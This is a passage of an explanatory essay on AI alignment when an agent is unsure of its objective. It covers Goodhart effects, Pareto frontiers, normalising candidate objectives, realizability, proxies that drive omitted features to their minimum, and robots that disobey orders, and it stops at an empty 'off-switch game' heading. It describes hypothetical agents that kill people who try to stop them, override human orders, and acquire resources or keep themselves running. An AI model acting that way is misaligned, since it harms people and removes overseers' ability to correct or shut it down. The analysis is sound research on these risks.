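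Armstrong argues that this policy is justified under both candidates, although it looks like a typical Goodhart failure because a tiny lead in probability makes the right square irrelevant. Suppose someone wants only reward on the right and must choose the robot's rule before anyone knows which candidate will be more probable. If each is equally likely to come out ahead, the rule "maximise the more probable candidate" gives this person a 50% chance of the full reward, or an expected 0.5 points per turn. A robot that divided its time evenly would get them slightly less, because it would lose turns in the middle. The same reasoning applies to someone who wants only reward on the left, so both would accept the rule in advance, although one of them will regret it later.

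The agreement is weaker than it sounds because, as Armstrong points out, both people would be equally happy with a robot that always maximised the less probable candidate or tossed a coin. They would also object if they expected the correct objective to receive a low probability. The argument also requires linear returns. If the value of time on a square grew with the square root of that time, half the turns for certain would be worth 71% of the maximum, so both people would prefer that to a 50% chance of getting every turn.

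Armstrong thinks we fear extreme outcomes largely because we know that our values have diminishing returns, even when we model them as linear. Suppose the value of a world is √friendship + √fun, and it has 100 units of each. Exchanging one unit of friendship for one of fun loses only 0.00025 points out of 20. Exchanging all 100 loses 5.86 points, more than 20,000 times as much. A linear model that fits the small exchange almost perfectly would predict almost no loss from the large one.

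### Splitting a budget

Suppose an agent divides a budget between two candidate objectives. It spends a share s on candidate 1, which has probability p, and the rest on candidate 2. If spending a share s on a candidate produces value f(s), the agent maximises

p f(s) + (1 − p) f(1 − s)

The table shows the result when p is 60%.

| Returns, f(s) | Best share for candidate 1 | Average score at the best share | Average score of an even split |
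|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, s | 100% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Square root, √s | 69% | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Squared, s² | 100% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

With square-root returns, the agent moves money between the candidates until the last unit spent on each is worth the same. This gives

s = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²) = 0.36/0.52 ≈ 69%

Squared returns suit projects that are worth little until they are nearly complete, such as a bridge. The agent does better by finishing one bridge than by dividing its resources between candidates. The worst possible split gives candidate 1 a share of 40%, with an average score of 0.24, even though the last unit spent on each candidate then adds the same expected value.

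An improbable candidate gets a substantial share of the budget only if returns diminish strongly enough. With square-root returns, a candidate with a probability of 90% gets 98.8% of the budget. If returns barely diminish, as with f(s) = s^0.9, a candidate with a probability of 60% gets 98%. Logarithmic returns give each candidate a share equal to its probability. Maximising the geometric average produced the same division when returns on paperclips and staples were linear, because it is equivalent to maximising the average of the logarithms.

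Armstrong gives his robot very mildly diminishing returns. After n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1), which is about an eighth of a point after 1,000 turns and a fifteenth after a million. He also makes the robot value later rewards slightly less, because otherwise it could always put off going right and no policy would be optimal. The robot then keeps returning to both squares forever, whatever its probabilities.

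The robot can still divide its time very unevenly. Suppose it is 60% sure of the left candidate and patient enough that the effort of crossing hardly matters. By the time it has spent 100 turns on the right, it will have spent about 1,650 on the left. After 10,000 turns on the right, the left total will be about 1.65 million, so the right square will have had only 0.6% of its time by then. At Armstrong's original 50.1%, the split stays close to even.

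### The shape of the Pareto frontier

These results follow a general rule, which is clearest on a graph. Plot each outcome as a point, with its score under candidate 1 on the horizontal axis and its score under candidate 2 on the vertical axis. The Pareto frontier consists of the outcomes from which neither candidate can gain without the other losing. Outcomes with the same average score lie on a straight line,

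pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂ = constant

and a higher average moves this line outward without changing its slope. The agent picks the point where the line last touches the frontier.

With square-root returns, the frontier for the budget is a quarter circle that curves outward, so the line touches it between its ends. If p changes slightly, the line tilts and the agent's choice moves slightly along the curve. With linear returns, the frontier is a straight line, and the agent chooses one end unless the slopes match exactly. With squared returns, the frontier curves inward, so an even split scores only 0.25 under each candidate, and the agent again chooses one end.

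Armstrong notes that a bulging frontier also limits the harm from small errors in probability. Suppose p should be 49.9% but the agent believes it is 50.1%. With square-root returns, this error raises candidate 1's share of the budget from 49.8% to 50.2%, whereas with linear returns it raises the share from zero to 100%.

An agent may not compromise even when the frontier bulges outward. In the earlier budget for happiness and beauty, it gives up beauty entirely once it is about 95% sure of the happiness objective. At that end of the frontier, producing a little beauty means giving up a fixed amount of happiness per unit, which isn't worthwhile if the beauty objective is improbable enough. Square-root returns avoid this problem because the first tiny amount spent on a neglected candidate is worth far more per unit than later spending. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that real frontiers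 will often bulge in some places and sag in others. The agent would then skip the sagging stretches, but it would usually still serve more than one candidate because of the bulges.

### Options that serve both candidates

The frontier can also bulge because some options are good under several candidates. Armstrong adds two squares to his robot's world that both candidates reward, one with 0.7 points and the other with 0.5. Another version replaces these with antagonistic squares, which earn 1.5 points under one candidate and lose 0.1 under the other. The table gives the scores, with averages for a robot that is 50.1% or 70% sure of the left candidate.

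| Square | Left candidate | Right candidate | Average at 50.1% | Average at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Shared, favouring left | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Shared, favouring right | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Antagonistic, favouring left | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.70 | 1.02 |
| Antagonistic, favouring right | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

When the more probable candidate has a probability of 50.1%, the robot in the first version goes to the shared square that slightly favours the left. Compared with the left square, this scores 0.3 points less under that candidate but 0.5 more under the other. An agent that maximised only its most probable candidate would choose the left square instead. The robot compromises only while both candidates have a probability below 62.5%, so at 70% it also chooses the left square.

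With the antagonistic squares, the robot chooses the one that favours the left candidate and so does slight harm under the right candidate. If both kinds of square were available, it would still choose the antagonistic one, because that averages 0.70 rather than 0.60. A wider search can therefore lead the robot to choose a more rewarding extreme over a compromise.

Armstrong first described the antagonistic case as negative-sum, but corrected the post after a commenter pointed out that this case has a higher total reward than the shared squares, 1.4 points compared with 1.2. Whether the agent compromises depends on whether the compromise lies outside the straight line between the extremes, not on the total reward.

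Armstrong expects some objectives to be antagonistic, such as keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism, which in its strictest form values only the reduction of suffering. A commenter feared that limited resources would make most candidate objectives antagonistic. Armstrong replied that people in an economy also have limited resources, yet most of their dealings benefit both sides. Cooperation can advance independent goals that draw on the same limited resources, but when two goals are antagonistic, achieving one is itself a loss under the other.

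### A compromise can still be extreme

Demski's paperclip and staple example shows what a successful compromise might look like. Let e be the efficiency of the combined object, which works as both, meaning the number the agent can make as a fraction of the number of ordinary paperclips or staples. If the agent gives the paperclip objective a probability p of at least 50%, its options score as follows:

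Only paperclips: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Only combined objects: p × e + (1 − p) × e = e

The combined object is the better choice only if e is greater than p. The more confident the agent is, the less extra material the combined object can use. The limit is 1.67 times as much material as a paperclip at a probability of 60%, 1.11 times at 90%, and 1.01 times at 99%.

In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reader suggests that good compromises may be common when the candidate objectives are different guesses about what causes the same thing. For example, if designers aren't sure which brain chemicals produce happiness, each candidate might measure a different one. Real happiness may raise several of these measures at once, whereas drugging rats to produce endorphins raises only one. Demski agrees that such overlap would help, but notes that it is an extra assumption about the candidates.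 The reader also concedes that averaging can't fix a bad enough set of measures.

Even when the combined object is the best option, the agent fills the universe with it. The resulting state scores well under both candidate objectives, so it isn't narrow, but it is as extreme as a universe of paperclips and no safer for people.

Demski makes a more general version of this point in the same discussion. Ordinary plans may score fairly well under every plausible candidate, but there are far fewer of them than unusual plans. Unless an ordinary plan already achieves the highest possible score, the agent will look among the unusual ones for something better. He asks why it wouldn't find unusual plans that score higher under many candidates than any ordinary plan could.

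Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* is more hopeful, conjecturing that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. But people would probably interfere with an agent that was converting their planet into office supplies, whichever kind it was making. They would then fall under the exception, and both candidate objectives would favour removing them.

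### Candidates with larger stakes

So far, roughly the same amount has been at stake under each candidate objective. If the stakes differ enough, adding an improbable candidate can make an agent more extreme than it would be if it were certain of the objective. Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* illustrates this with three theories of what makes a population good. Average utilitarianism values average wellbeing, total utilitarianism values the sum, and "exponential utilitarianism" values average wellbeing multiplied by two to the power of the population.

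Suppose an agent can create one person with a wellbeing of 10, or 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 1 each, or 10,000 people with a wellbeing of 0.05 each.

| Theory | 1 person | 1,000 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Total | 10 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Exponential | 20 | about 10³⁰¹ | about 10³⁰⁰⁹ |

An agent that is certain of average utilitarianism creates one happy person. If it gives total utilitarianism a probability of just 1%, it creates 1,000 people instead, because the probability-weighted value is 10.99 for 1,000 people and 10 for one. If it also gives a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰ to exponential utilitarianism, which almost nobody believes, that theory determines its choice, and it creates 10,000 people whose lives are barely worth living.

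Designers can't solve this by giving the theories fixed weights. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* considers weights that make total and average wellbeing count about equally for the present population. If technology then allowed a much larger population, total wellbeing could become so important that the average no longer affected the outcome.

A candidate can also come to dominate because its returns diminish more slowly. Suppose one candidate has a probability of 99% and values spending at its square root, while another has a probability of 1% and values spending linearly. With a units for the first and b for the second, the agent maximises

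0.99√a + 0.01b

The agent spends its first 2,450 units on the probable candidate objective, after which each further unit is worth more under the improbable one. With the same beliefs, an agent with 1,000 units spends nothing on the improbable candidate, while an agent with a million units gives it 99.75% of the budget. A commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* raised this problem for agents that are unsure how quickly returns diminish, and Armstrong replied that designers should rescale the slower candidates.

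Some candidate objectives dominate because they are easy to raise. Armstrong contrasts making people's lives flourish with increasing a variable that is supposed to record flourishing. Suppose the genuine objective has a probability of 90% and gains 1 point per unit of resources, while the easy proxy has a probability of 10% and gains 20 points. The expected gains are 0.9 and 2, so an agent maximizing expected value puts all its resources into the proxy. An agent with many candidates will probably have some that are both easy to raise and not too improbable. Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the prize.

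A candidate objective does little harm if the agent can satisfy it completely with few resources. If the proxy reached its maximum after using 1% of the resources, the agent could spend the rest on the genuine objective. But many plausible moral views may be hard to satisfy. *No Easy Eutopia*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, finds it surprisingly difficult to specify a plausible view on which near-best futures are easy to reach. If each candidate gives most of its value to a small set of nearly perfect futures, a compromise may score poorly under all of them. The frontier then curves inward, as it does with the half-built bridges.

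### Putting candidates on a common scale

To prevent this kind of domination, designers can normalise the candidates, or rescale their scores before averaging them. Philosophers have studied the same problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares several methods by how well they give theories of equal probability an "equal say".

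Range normalisation sets the difference between each candidate's best and worst options to 1. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets this difference as the most utility someone would give up to take a decision away from an agent that wanted the exact opposite. In the reservoir example, one candidate in a hundred assigned draining such high utility that it outweighed the other 99. After normalisation, draining scores 1 under that candidate and 0 under the rest. Its average is 0.01, compared with 0.99 for a normal year, so the agent does not drain the reservoir.

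However, normalising within a single decision can also remove the caution that large stakes provide. Suppose draining the reservoir is slightly better under candidate objectives with a total probability of 60%, but catastrophic under the remaining 40%. With only two options, range normalisation turns both the slight benefit and the catastrophe into a difference of 1, so the agent follows the more probable candidates and drains the reservoir.

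Partly for this reason, *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for normalising each theory across all the decisions someone might face. A theory can then treat some decisions as much more important than others. Normalising separately for each decision can also produce circular choices, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. However, people rarely know where an option falls in a theory's full range, and the paper acknowledges that the broader method may be hard to use in practice.

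Range normalisation also distorts comparisons because it depends entirely on the best and worst options. In the paper's example, Sophie is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism whose value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% sure of a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If the family has four members, and a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, saving them gains only one five-billionth of the utilitarian range, while lying loses the entire range of the other theory. Under range normalisation, Sophie should therefore tell the truth unless her probability for the theory that forbids lying is below about one in five billion.

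Variance normalisation rescales each candidate theory's scores to have the same standard deviation across all the options. The paper gives a geometric argument for preferring this method. A theory that scores every option equally has no influence on a decision, so a theory's influence can be measured by how far its scores are from being equal. Equal influence then means equal standard deviation if distance is measured in the usual straight-line way, or equal range if only the largest gap counts.

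A second argument in the paper treats the theories as voters. Variance normalisation is the only method under which the improvement in the expected outcome from a tiny increase in a theory's probability, valued under that theory, is the same for every theory.

Equal influence in this sense can still favour extreme states. Suppose there are 100 options. Candidate 1 scores one option at 1, one at 0 and the other 98 at 0.5. Candidate 2 scores half the options at 0 and half at 1. The agent is choosing between candidate 1's favourite, which scores 0 under candidate 2, and an ordinary option that scores 0.5 under candidate 1 and 1 under candidate 2. With range normalisation, the agent takes candidate 1's favourite only if candidate 1 has a probability above 67%.

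Variance normalisation magnifies candidate 1's scores because their standard deviation is much smaller, so the threshold falls to 22%. If there were a million options and candidate 1 still scored all but two of them at 0.5, the threshold would fall to about 0.3%. The paper's choice to give theories like candidate 1 more influence than range normalisation does is well motivated, since Sophie's case shows how little influence they can otherwise have. But the same adjustment also strengthens any candidate that gives enormous scores to a few rare states, which an optimiser is good at finding.

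Variance also depends on how designers count the options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* shows that adding an exact copy of an option can change the result. Suppose candidate 1 scores options A, B and C at 1, 0 and 0, while candidate 2 scores them at 0, 1 and 0. An agent that is 52% sure of candidate 1 chooses A. Listing A twice raises the standard deviation of candidate 1's scores and lowers that of candidate 2's, so the agent switches to B. Irrelevant details, such as the exact colour of a distant star, can have a similar effect by dividing one situation into several. Range normalisation avoids both problems.

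In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong prefers to normalise each candidate by the gap between its best option and its average one, because an agent's job is to improve on what random behaviour would achieve. A candidate that scores 99 options at 1 and one disaster at 0 has a gap of 0.01, while one that scores 99 options at 0 and one triumph at 1 has a gap of 0.99. After normalisation, the disaster counts 99 times as much as the triumph. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* rejects the method for this asymmetry, but designers who mainly fear catastrophes might welcome it. They would also have to define random behaviour, which *Best utility normalisation method to date?* describes as difficult.

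A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested normalising the candidate objectives so that an extra dollar is equally valuable under each, then found that this could itself create an extreme outcome. With logarithmic returns, which should protect a candidate from getting nothing, a candidate that receives less money gains more from each extra dollar, so normalisation reduces its weight. It then receives even less money, and eventually it gets nothing.

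Normalisation can limit the influence of improbable candidates, but it doesn't make ordinary states attractive. Suppose an agent can create futures so good that an ordinary state scores only 0.005 on every candidate's scale from 0 to 1. A narrow state that scores 1 under a candidate with a probability of 1%, and 0 under all the others, has an average score of 0.01, which is twice the ordinary state's average.

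### Conditions for a compromise

An agent that maximises the average and can learn nothing more will usually prefer a compromise to an extreme that serves one candidate if:

- returns diminish quickly enough, or enough options serve several candidates, for the Pareto frontier to bulge outward;
- no candidate is so probable that the agent does best by abandoning the others;
- the candidates share a scale on which an improbable one can't outweigh the rest.

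For the agent to stay near ordinary states as well, those states must score almost as high as anything else it can reach.

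## What happens when the right objective is not among the candidates

A compromise between candidate objectives protects people only if the true objective has enough influence on it. Designers can fail to ensure this in three ways:

- Every candidate leaves out a feature that people care about.
- The candidates include the feature but give it the wrong role, for example by treating a means as an end.
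- The true objective is among the candidates but is so complex that the agent gives it almost no probability.

### Why Bayesian guarantees need realizability

Realizability is the assumption that the true objective is one of the candidates. It requires only that the true objective starts with a probability above zero. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's probability by a measure of how well that candidate predicted the evidence, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero.

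Without realizability, an agent is still guaranteed to predict about as well as its best candidate, as Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain in MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*. Suppose a candidate starts with a probability of one in 1,000, and the agent is penalized according to how improbable it considered each observation. The agent's total penalty can exceed that candidate's by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however long it observes.

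Demski and Garrabrant warn that when the truth is not among the hypotheses an agent considers (a failure of realizability), the agent may badly misestimate averages and hidden quantities, and its beliefs may swing back and forth forever. An objective is a hidden quantity, because the agent sees only what people do. It could predict their behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

For example, suppose a commuter takes the scenic road on half of her trips. The agent has two candidate objectives, and expects her to take that road 60% of the time under one and 40% under the other. Each trip shifts the odds between the two objectives by a factor of 1.5. After 10,000 trips, she will typically have made about 100 more trips on one road than the other, so the odds will be 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one, and the agent will be almost certain of a wrong objective. If it keeps watching,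 the other road will eventually take the lead, and the agent will become just as certain of the other wrong objective.

Demski adds in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that people may not have a true utility function. If they don't, he finds it unclear how to even ask how well the agent is doing.

### A feature that no candidate mentions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), studied what happens to features that an agent's objective leaves out. They describe the world by a list of features, each with a minimum value, and make four main assumptions:

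- People's utility rises with every feature.
- Every feature uses up limited resources.
- The agent's proxy rises with each feature it includes, but it doesn't include all of them.
- The agent changes the world gradually until the proxy approaches the highest score that resources allow.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers' true utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only revenue and engagement in the proxy the system maximizes. The squares of the four features can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 and the other two at 6, for a total of 16. If no feature can fall below zero, the system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. The total could reach 20 along the way. They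 found that true utility eventually falls whichever two features the designers choose for the proxy.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the proxy objective ends at its minimum. If one of these features were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy's score and spend the freed resources on a feature that the proxy includes. That would raise the score, so the agent would not have finished optimising.

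Their main theorem concerns people's utility. It assumes that for any level u, the affordable states with a utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either unaffordable or worse than u. The agent will then eventually push utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that some missing feature has a low enough minimum. The proof has three steps:

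1. Take all the affordable states with a utility of at least u, and find the one with the highest proxy score. Compactness guarantees that it exists.
2. Starting from this state, lower a missing feature and spend the resources on an included one. This gives a higher proxy score.
3. The agent will eventually exceed the score from step 1. Any state that does so must have a utility below u, because step 1 already found the highest score among the others.

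The happiness and beauty budget satisfies this assumption. If beauty could fall to −100 instead of stopping at zero, an agent that maximised happiness would lower it that far. Happiness would rise from 4.25 to 4.32, but the total of happiness and beauty would fall from 4.25 to −95.7.

Averaging doesn't help if every candidate leaves out the same feature, because the average leaves it out too, and the proof applies whatever probabilities the candidates have. A worst-case rule also fails, because the agent can lower the missing feature to free resources and raise every included feature a little. This improves its score under every candidate, including the one with the lowest score. A quantilizer does better because its limit on expected harm holds even if no candidate accounts for the harm.

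### Neth's criticism of the theorem

Neth accepts that the agent will minimise missing features, but he attacks the compactness assumption as both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm unless a missing feature can fall far enough. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Suppose people's utility is

1/(1 + e^−(x + y))

which always lies between 0 and 1. It ranks states exactly as x + y does, so maximising happiness alone does harm in the same cases. Yet this function violates the assumption, and the theorem doesn't apply.

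Neth replaces compactness with conditions that don't depend on how far utility can fall. One of them, Minimal Balance, requires that at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum in every best feasible state. Under this condition, an agent that maximises the proxy misses the best outcome, though people may still end up better off than they started. Under his stronger condition, Actual Balance, they can't end up better off.

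He also measures how much people lose when the agent maximises the proxy instead of their true utility. In the happiness and beauty budget, they lose about 2.4 units, so finding and using the true objective is worthwhile if doing so reduces their utility by less than that. His results describe the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins.

Neth's criticism changes the conditions for harm, but it doesn't show that the mixture prevents harm. He notes that even a set of proxies can miss important features that nobody can measure.

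### A means treated as an end

An agent can also do great harm when its candidate objectives include the relevant feature. For instance, in Armstrong's model of goods, necessities and disasters, an agent that mistakes a necessity for an ordinary good may trade it away.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small error in the reward can lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal. In its main example, an agent can earn M points by reaching a terminal goal, but must then spend a very long time in a common state. The proxy reward is correct except that it also gives M/20 points for being at an instrumental goal, a state that should matter only as a means. The agent gets the highest average proxy reward by staying at the instrumental goal.

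A faulty candidate can make an agent that uses a mixture act wrongly even when the agent considers that candidate improbable. Suppose M is 100 and each visit to the terminal goal takes about 1,000 steps, so that pursuing it earns about 0.1 points per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 points per step under the faulty candidate and nothing under the correct one. An agent that gives the faulty candidate a probability of 3% expects 0.15 points per step from staying, so it stays, even though it is 97% sure of the true objective.

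### A true objective with too little weight

Designers could try to guarantee realizability by including every objective that a computer can represent. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similarly broad prior for predictions, the Solomonoff prior, which covers every possible program. It gives a program n bits long a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, as if each bit were chosen by a coin toss. A similar prior over objectives would strongly favour simple ones.

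If the true objective takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a simple proxy, it starts out about 10³⁰¹ times less probable. Suppose each informative human decision doubles its odds. The agent then needs 1,000 such decisions before it considers the two equally likely. Decisions that both objectives explain equally well don't change the odds, and in familiar situations nearly all decisions may be of this kind.

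Until then, the true objective barely affects the agent's choices. Suppose an ordinary state scores 0.5 under both objectives and an extreme state scores 1 under the proxy. At the initial probabilities, the agent would avoid the extreme state only if that state scored below about −5 × 10³⁰⁰ under the true objective.

### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

An agent may be very uncertain about its objective and still be certain about the part that makes it dangerous. Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is certain that it should make paperclips, but thinks only that the colour is probably blue. When people try to stop it, it asks them for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

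If the AI had considered three colours equally likely, asking people would raise its chance of choosing the right one from a third to certainty, so it would have a strong reason to ask. But every objective it considers involves making paperclips, so nothing it learned about colours would make it stop. Alexander uses the story to explain MIRI's objection to Russell's assistance games, which is about what an agent does once it has learned all it can.

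Russell replied that the example requires a prior that gives zero probability to everything except paperclips in a few colours. He added that the prior could exclude the true objective and still be good enough. If maximising one of the objectives it included gave people 99.9% of the achievable utility, they would probably still do far better than by their own efforts.

Yudkowsky answered that nobody knows how to state a learning rule that would bring the agent's objective that close to human values. With any rule people can state today, he expects the agent's final average objective to be far enough from those values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. Alexander thinks the disagreement depends on whether the AI could form a wrong model of human values that it cannot correct.

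Russell's 99.9% figure measures the outcome of optimisation, not how similar the two objectives look. An agent whose objective correctly includes 999 of 1,000 features might still reduce the last one to its minimum. People could then lose 0.1% of the value or nearly all of it, depending on how much they need that feature.

### Robots with the wrong list of features

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a person who gives a robot one order per round, choosing from ten possible actions. She sometimes makes mistakes, but she orders better actions more often than worse ones. The robot uses the orders to estimate how much she values each of ten features, then takes the action it thinks is best for her, even if she ordered another. If its model is correct and it makes the best use of the evidence, it will on average do at least as well as a robot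 that always obeys.

The researchers then gave the robot the wrong list of features. When features were missing, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the list included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than with the correct list, but it still did better than one that always obeyed, and its performance eventually reached the maximum. Milli and colleagues conclude that it is far better to include too many features than too few.

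If a robot's candidate objectives leave out something a person cares about, a good order can look like a mistake to the robot. Suppose a gardener tells it to mow around some wildflowers, but its candidate objectives cover only time and fuel. None of them gives a good explanation for the detour.

Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features. Their robot estimates the person's values by choosing the feature weights that make her orders most probable. With only one order to go on, it disobeys only if no weights could make the ordered action the best one. Such orders should be rare if the robot's list of features is complete. The robot therefore obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its features could explain each one on its own. If too many orders fail the check, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original one when features were missing,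 and equally well when they weren't.

The test can work only if people's orders reflect the missing feature. If a feature never varies in familiar situations, people's orders won't reflect it, even though an optimiser might later push it to an extreme. The simulations were also simple, with independent rounds and a reward that was linear in the features.

### Defining the right objective by a procedure

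Armstrong agrees with Demski that his own approach needs realizability. In a comment on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, he says he meets this requirement by defining the right objective as whatever a specified procedure would construct from observations of people. Designers choose "normative assumptions", which determine how each observation changes the agent's estimate of people's values. The candidates must include everything the procedure could produce, so the right objective is among them by definition. Armstrong adds that designers don't have to foresee every problem, as long as the procedure would detect a problem when it arose.

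Demski replied that methods built to work without realizability would probably be more robust. Designers may have to manage with a smaller set of candidates, and people don't exactly have a utility function. Infra-Bayesianism is one attempt at a theory that doesn't assume realizability. Vanessa Kosoy, one of its developers, said in an episode of the podcast AXRP (2022) that its purpose was to analyse learning agents whose hypotheses may not include the real environment.

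Armstrong's definition guarantees that the procedure's result is among the candidates, but people might still reject it. Alexander makes a similar point about assistance games, where designers have to get the rules for inferring preferences right the first time. Russell considers this approach real progress. Someone who can't guess the square root of a trillion-digit number can still write an algorithm for it and prove the algorithm correct. Yudkowsky accepts that a correct rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he doubts that anyone knows one. The square root algorithm can also be proved correct only because mathematicians agree on what a square root is, and there is no such agreement about human values.

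### Rough weights and broad candidate sets

Armstrong's conclusion that designers can be imprecise about probabilities applies only if they leave nothing important out. For example, suppose people value happiness (x), beauty (y) and friendship (z) equally. Each can fall as low as −10, and the shared budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 20. The table shows what happens when the agent gives friendship too little weight.

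| Weight on friendship | Happiness and beauty, each | Friendship | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.74 | 2.74 | 8.21 |
| Half the correct weight | 3.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| A tenth | 3.25 | −0.07 | 6.43 |
| A hundredth | 3.31 | −3.33 | 3.30 |
| None | 3.32 | −10.00 | −3.36 |

An error of a factor of two in the weight lowers friendship very little. After that, each factor of ten lowers it by about 3.3 units, so a weight about 10,000 times too low is as bad as a weight of zero. Armstrong's conclusion therefore holds for moderate errors in the weights but not for the tiny probabilities that a complex objective might receive.

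Designers who fear leaving something out can use a very broad set of candidate objectives. A commenter on Demski's post suggests that this set need not include the true objective, as long as every plan people would veto is also unacceptable under at least one candidate. The commenter expects the agent to ask for clarification whenever a plan scores very badly under a plausible candidate. But asking has drawbacks, and Demski points out that an agent which maximises the average score across candidates will eventually go ahead with such a plan because it scores well enough under the others.

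If a single veto is enough to stop a plan, a large set of candidate objectives can stop almost every plan. Suppose each candidate has an independent 10% chance of wrongly vetoing a harmless plan. The plan then has a 35% chance of being approved with ten candidates, but only a 0.003% chance with 100.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar result for people who can replace the agent's proxy or switch the agent off at regular intervals. If people know only that the agent will raise the proxy, the agent might destroy a feature the proxy omits for a tiny increase in the proxy. The policy with the best worst case is to switch the agent off immediately, so people gain nothing from it.

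### Adding features along the way

People can do better than switching the agent off if it never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people then benefit by repeatedly updating the proxy to cover the features that currently matter most to them. If the agent can also hold all the other features constant, a version of this method leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that people must measure every feature and know how much each one matters, and that people use proxies because they usually can't do this.

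Armstrong would have the agent develop new features itself. He calls it "model splintering" when a concept that was clear in familiar situations no longer has one clear meaning in new ones. For example, doctors once had little need to distinguish a stopped heart from a dead brain, because one soon followed the other. Once ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had died, people had to decide which counted as death. *Technical model refinement formalism* represents a model as a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution, so that researchers can describe the move from one imperfect model to another.

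In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong describes an AI that creates and updates its own features, while designers supply only the reward function. When the reward's original definition breaks down, the AI extends it according to people's preferences about their own values, such as consistency, simplicity and respect for the individual. It checks its early extensions with people but keeps extending the reward when they can no longer guide it. If several extensions seem equally reasonable, it uses a conservative mixture of them. This mixture would still omit any feature that the AI had failed to notice.

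Recent work in robotics looks for features that the robot already has on its list but knows too little about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) starts from the observation that people keep a feature fairly constant across demonstrations when they are attending to it. Suppose someone shows a robot several times how to carry a cup of coffee. She always keeps the cup upright, but its distance from her laptop varies widely. She may not care about the laptop, or she may not have thought about it. The robot compares the variation with what it would expect in each case, then asks her about the uncertain features in ordinary language. After she gives new demonstrations, the robot combines them with the old ones, giving each set more weight for the features she was attending to at the time.

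*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to correct the robot's probabilities and to choose which options it asks people to compare. This could help when a feature has the wrong weight because nobody thought about it during training. But the method assumes the robot already has a list of possible features, which designers can write by hand, learn from data or get from a language model. A longer list makes an omission less likely, but the robot still can't ask about a feature that isn't on it.

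## What happens to caution as the agent learns

An agent whose candidate objectives include the right one can still do harm before it learns which one that is. Because it expects to learn this, it has a reason to hold back. But learning also removes the uncertainty that makes it cautious, so researchers disagree about how long the caution will last.

### Waiting before an irreversible step

Suppose an agent has two candidate objectives and is 60% sure that the first is correct. There are two extreme states, and the agent can never leave either one after entering it. State A scores 1 under the first objective and 0 under the second, and state B scores the reverse. Entering state A now has an expected value of 0.6. If the agent first finds out which objective is correct, it can enter the right state and score 1, but later. The agent waits if the discount factor, which is the present value of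 one point that arrives after the delay, is greater than 0.6.

The table shows roughly how long the agent would be willing to wait if each year of delay reduces a reward's value by 1% or 5%.

| Confidence in the more probable objective | Longest delay at 1% a year | Longest delay at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 51 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 10 years | 2 years |
| 99% | 1 year | 10 weeks |

This reason for caution doesn't require diminishing returns or a compromise that suits both objectives. However, it only delays the extreme state, and it weakens if the evidence is poor. If the agent expects only an 80% chance of choosing correctly after learning, waiting is worth 0.8g, and the agent waits only if g is above 0.75.

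The argument also depends on the step being irreversible. An agent that could change states freely would enter the first one immediately, collect what value it could, and move if that state turned out to be wrong. An agent therefore has this reason to wait only before steps it recognises as irreversible.

An agent can still act while it waits. Acquiring resources and staying switched on are useful under both objectives. Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent running and its options open. An agent that waits for decades might use that time to acquire resources that people need.

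### The off-switch game

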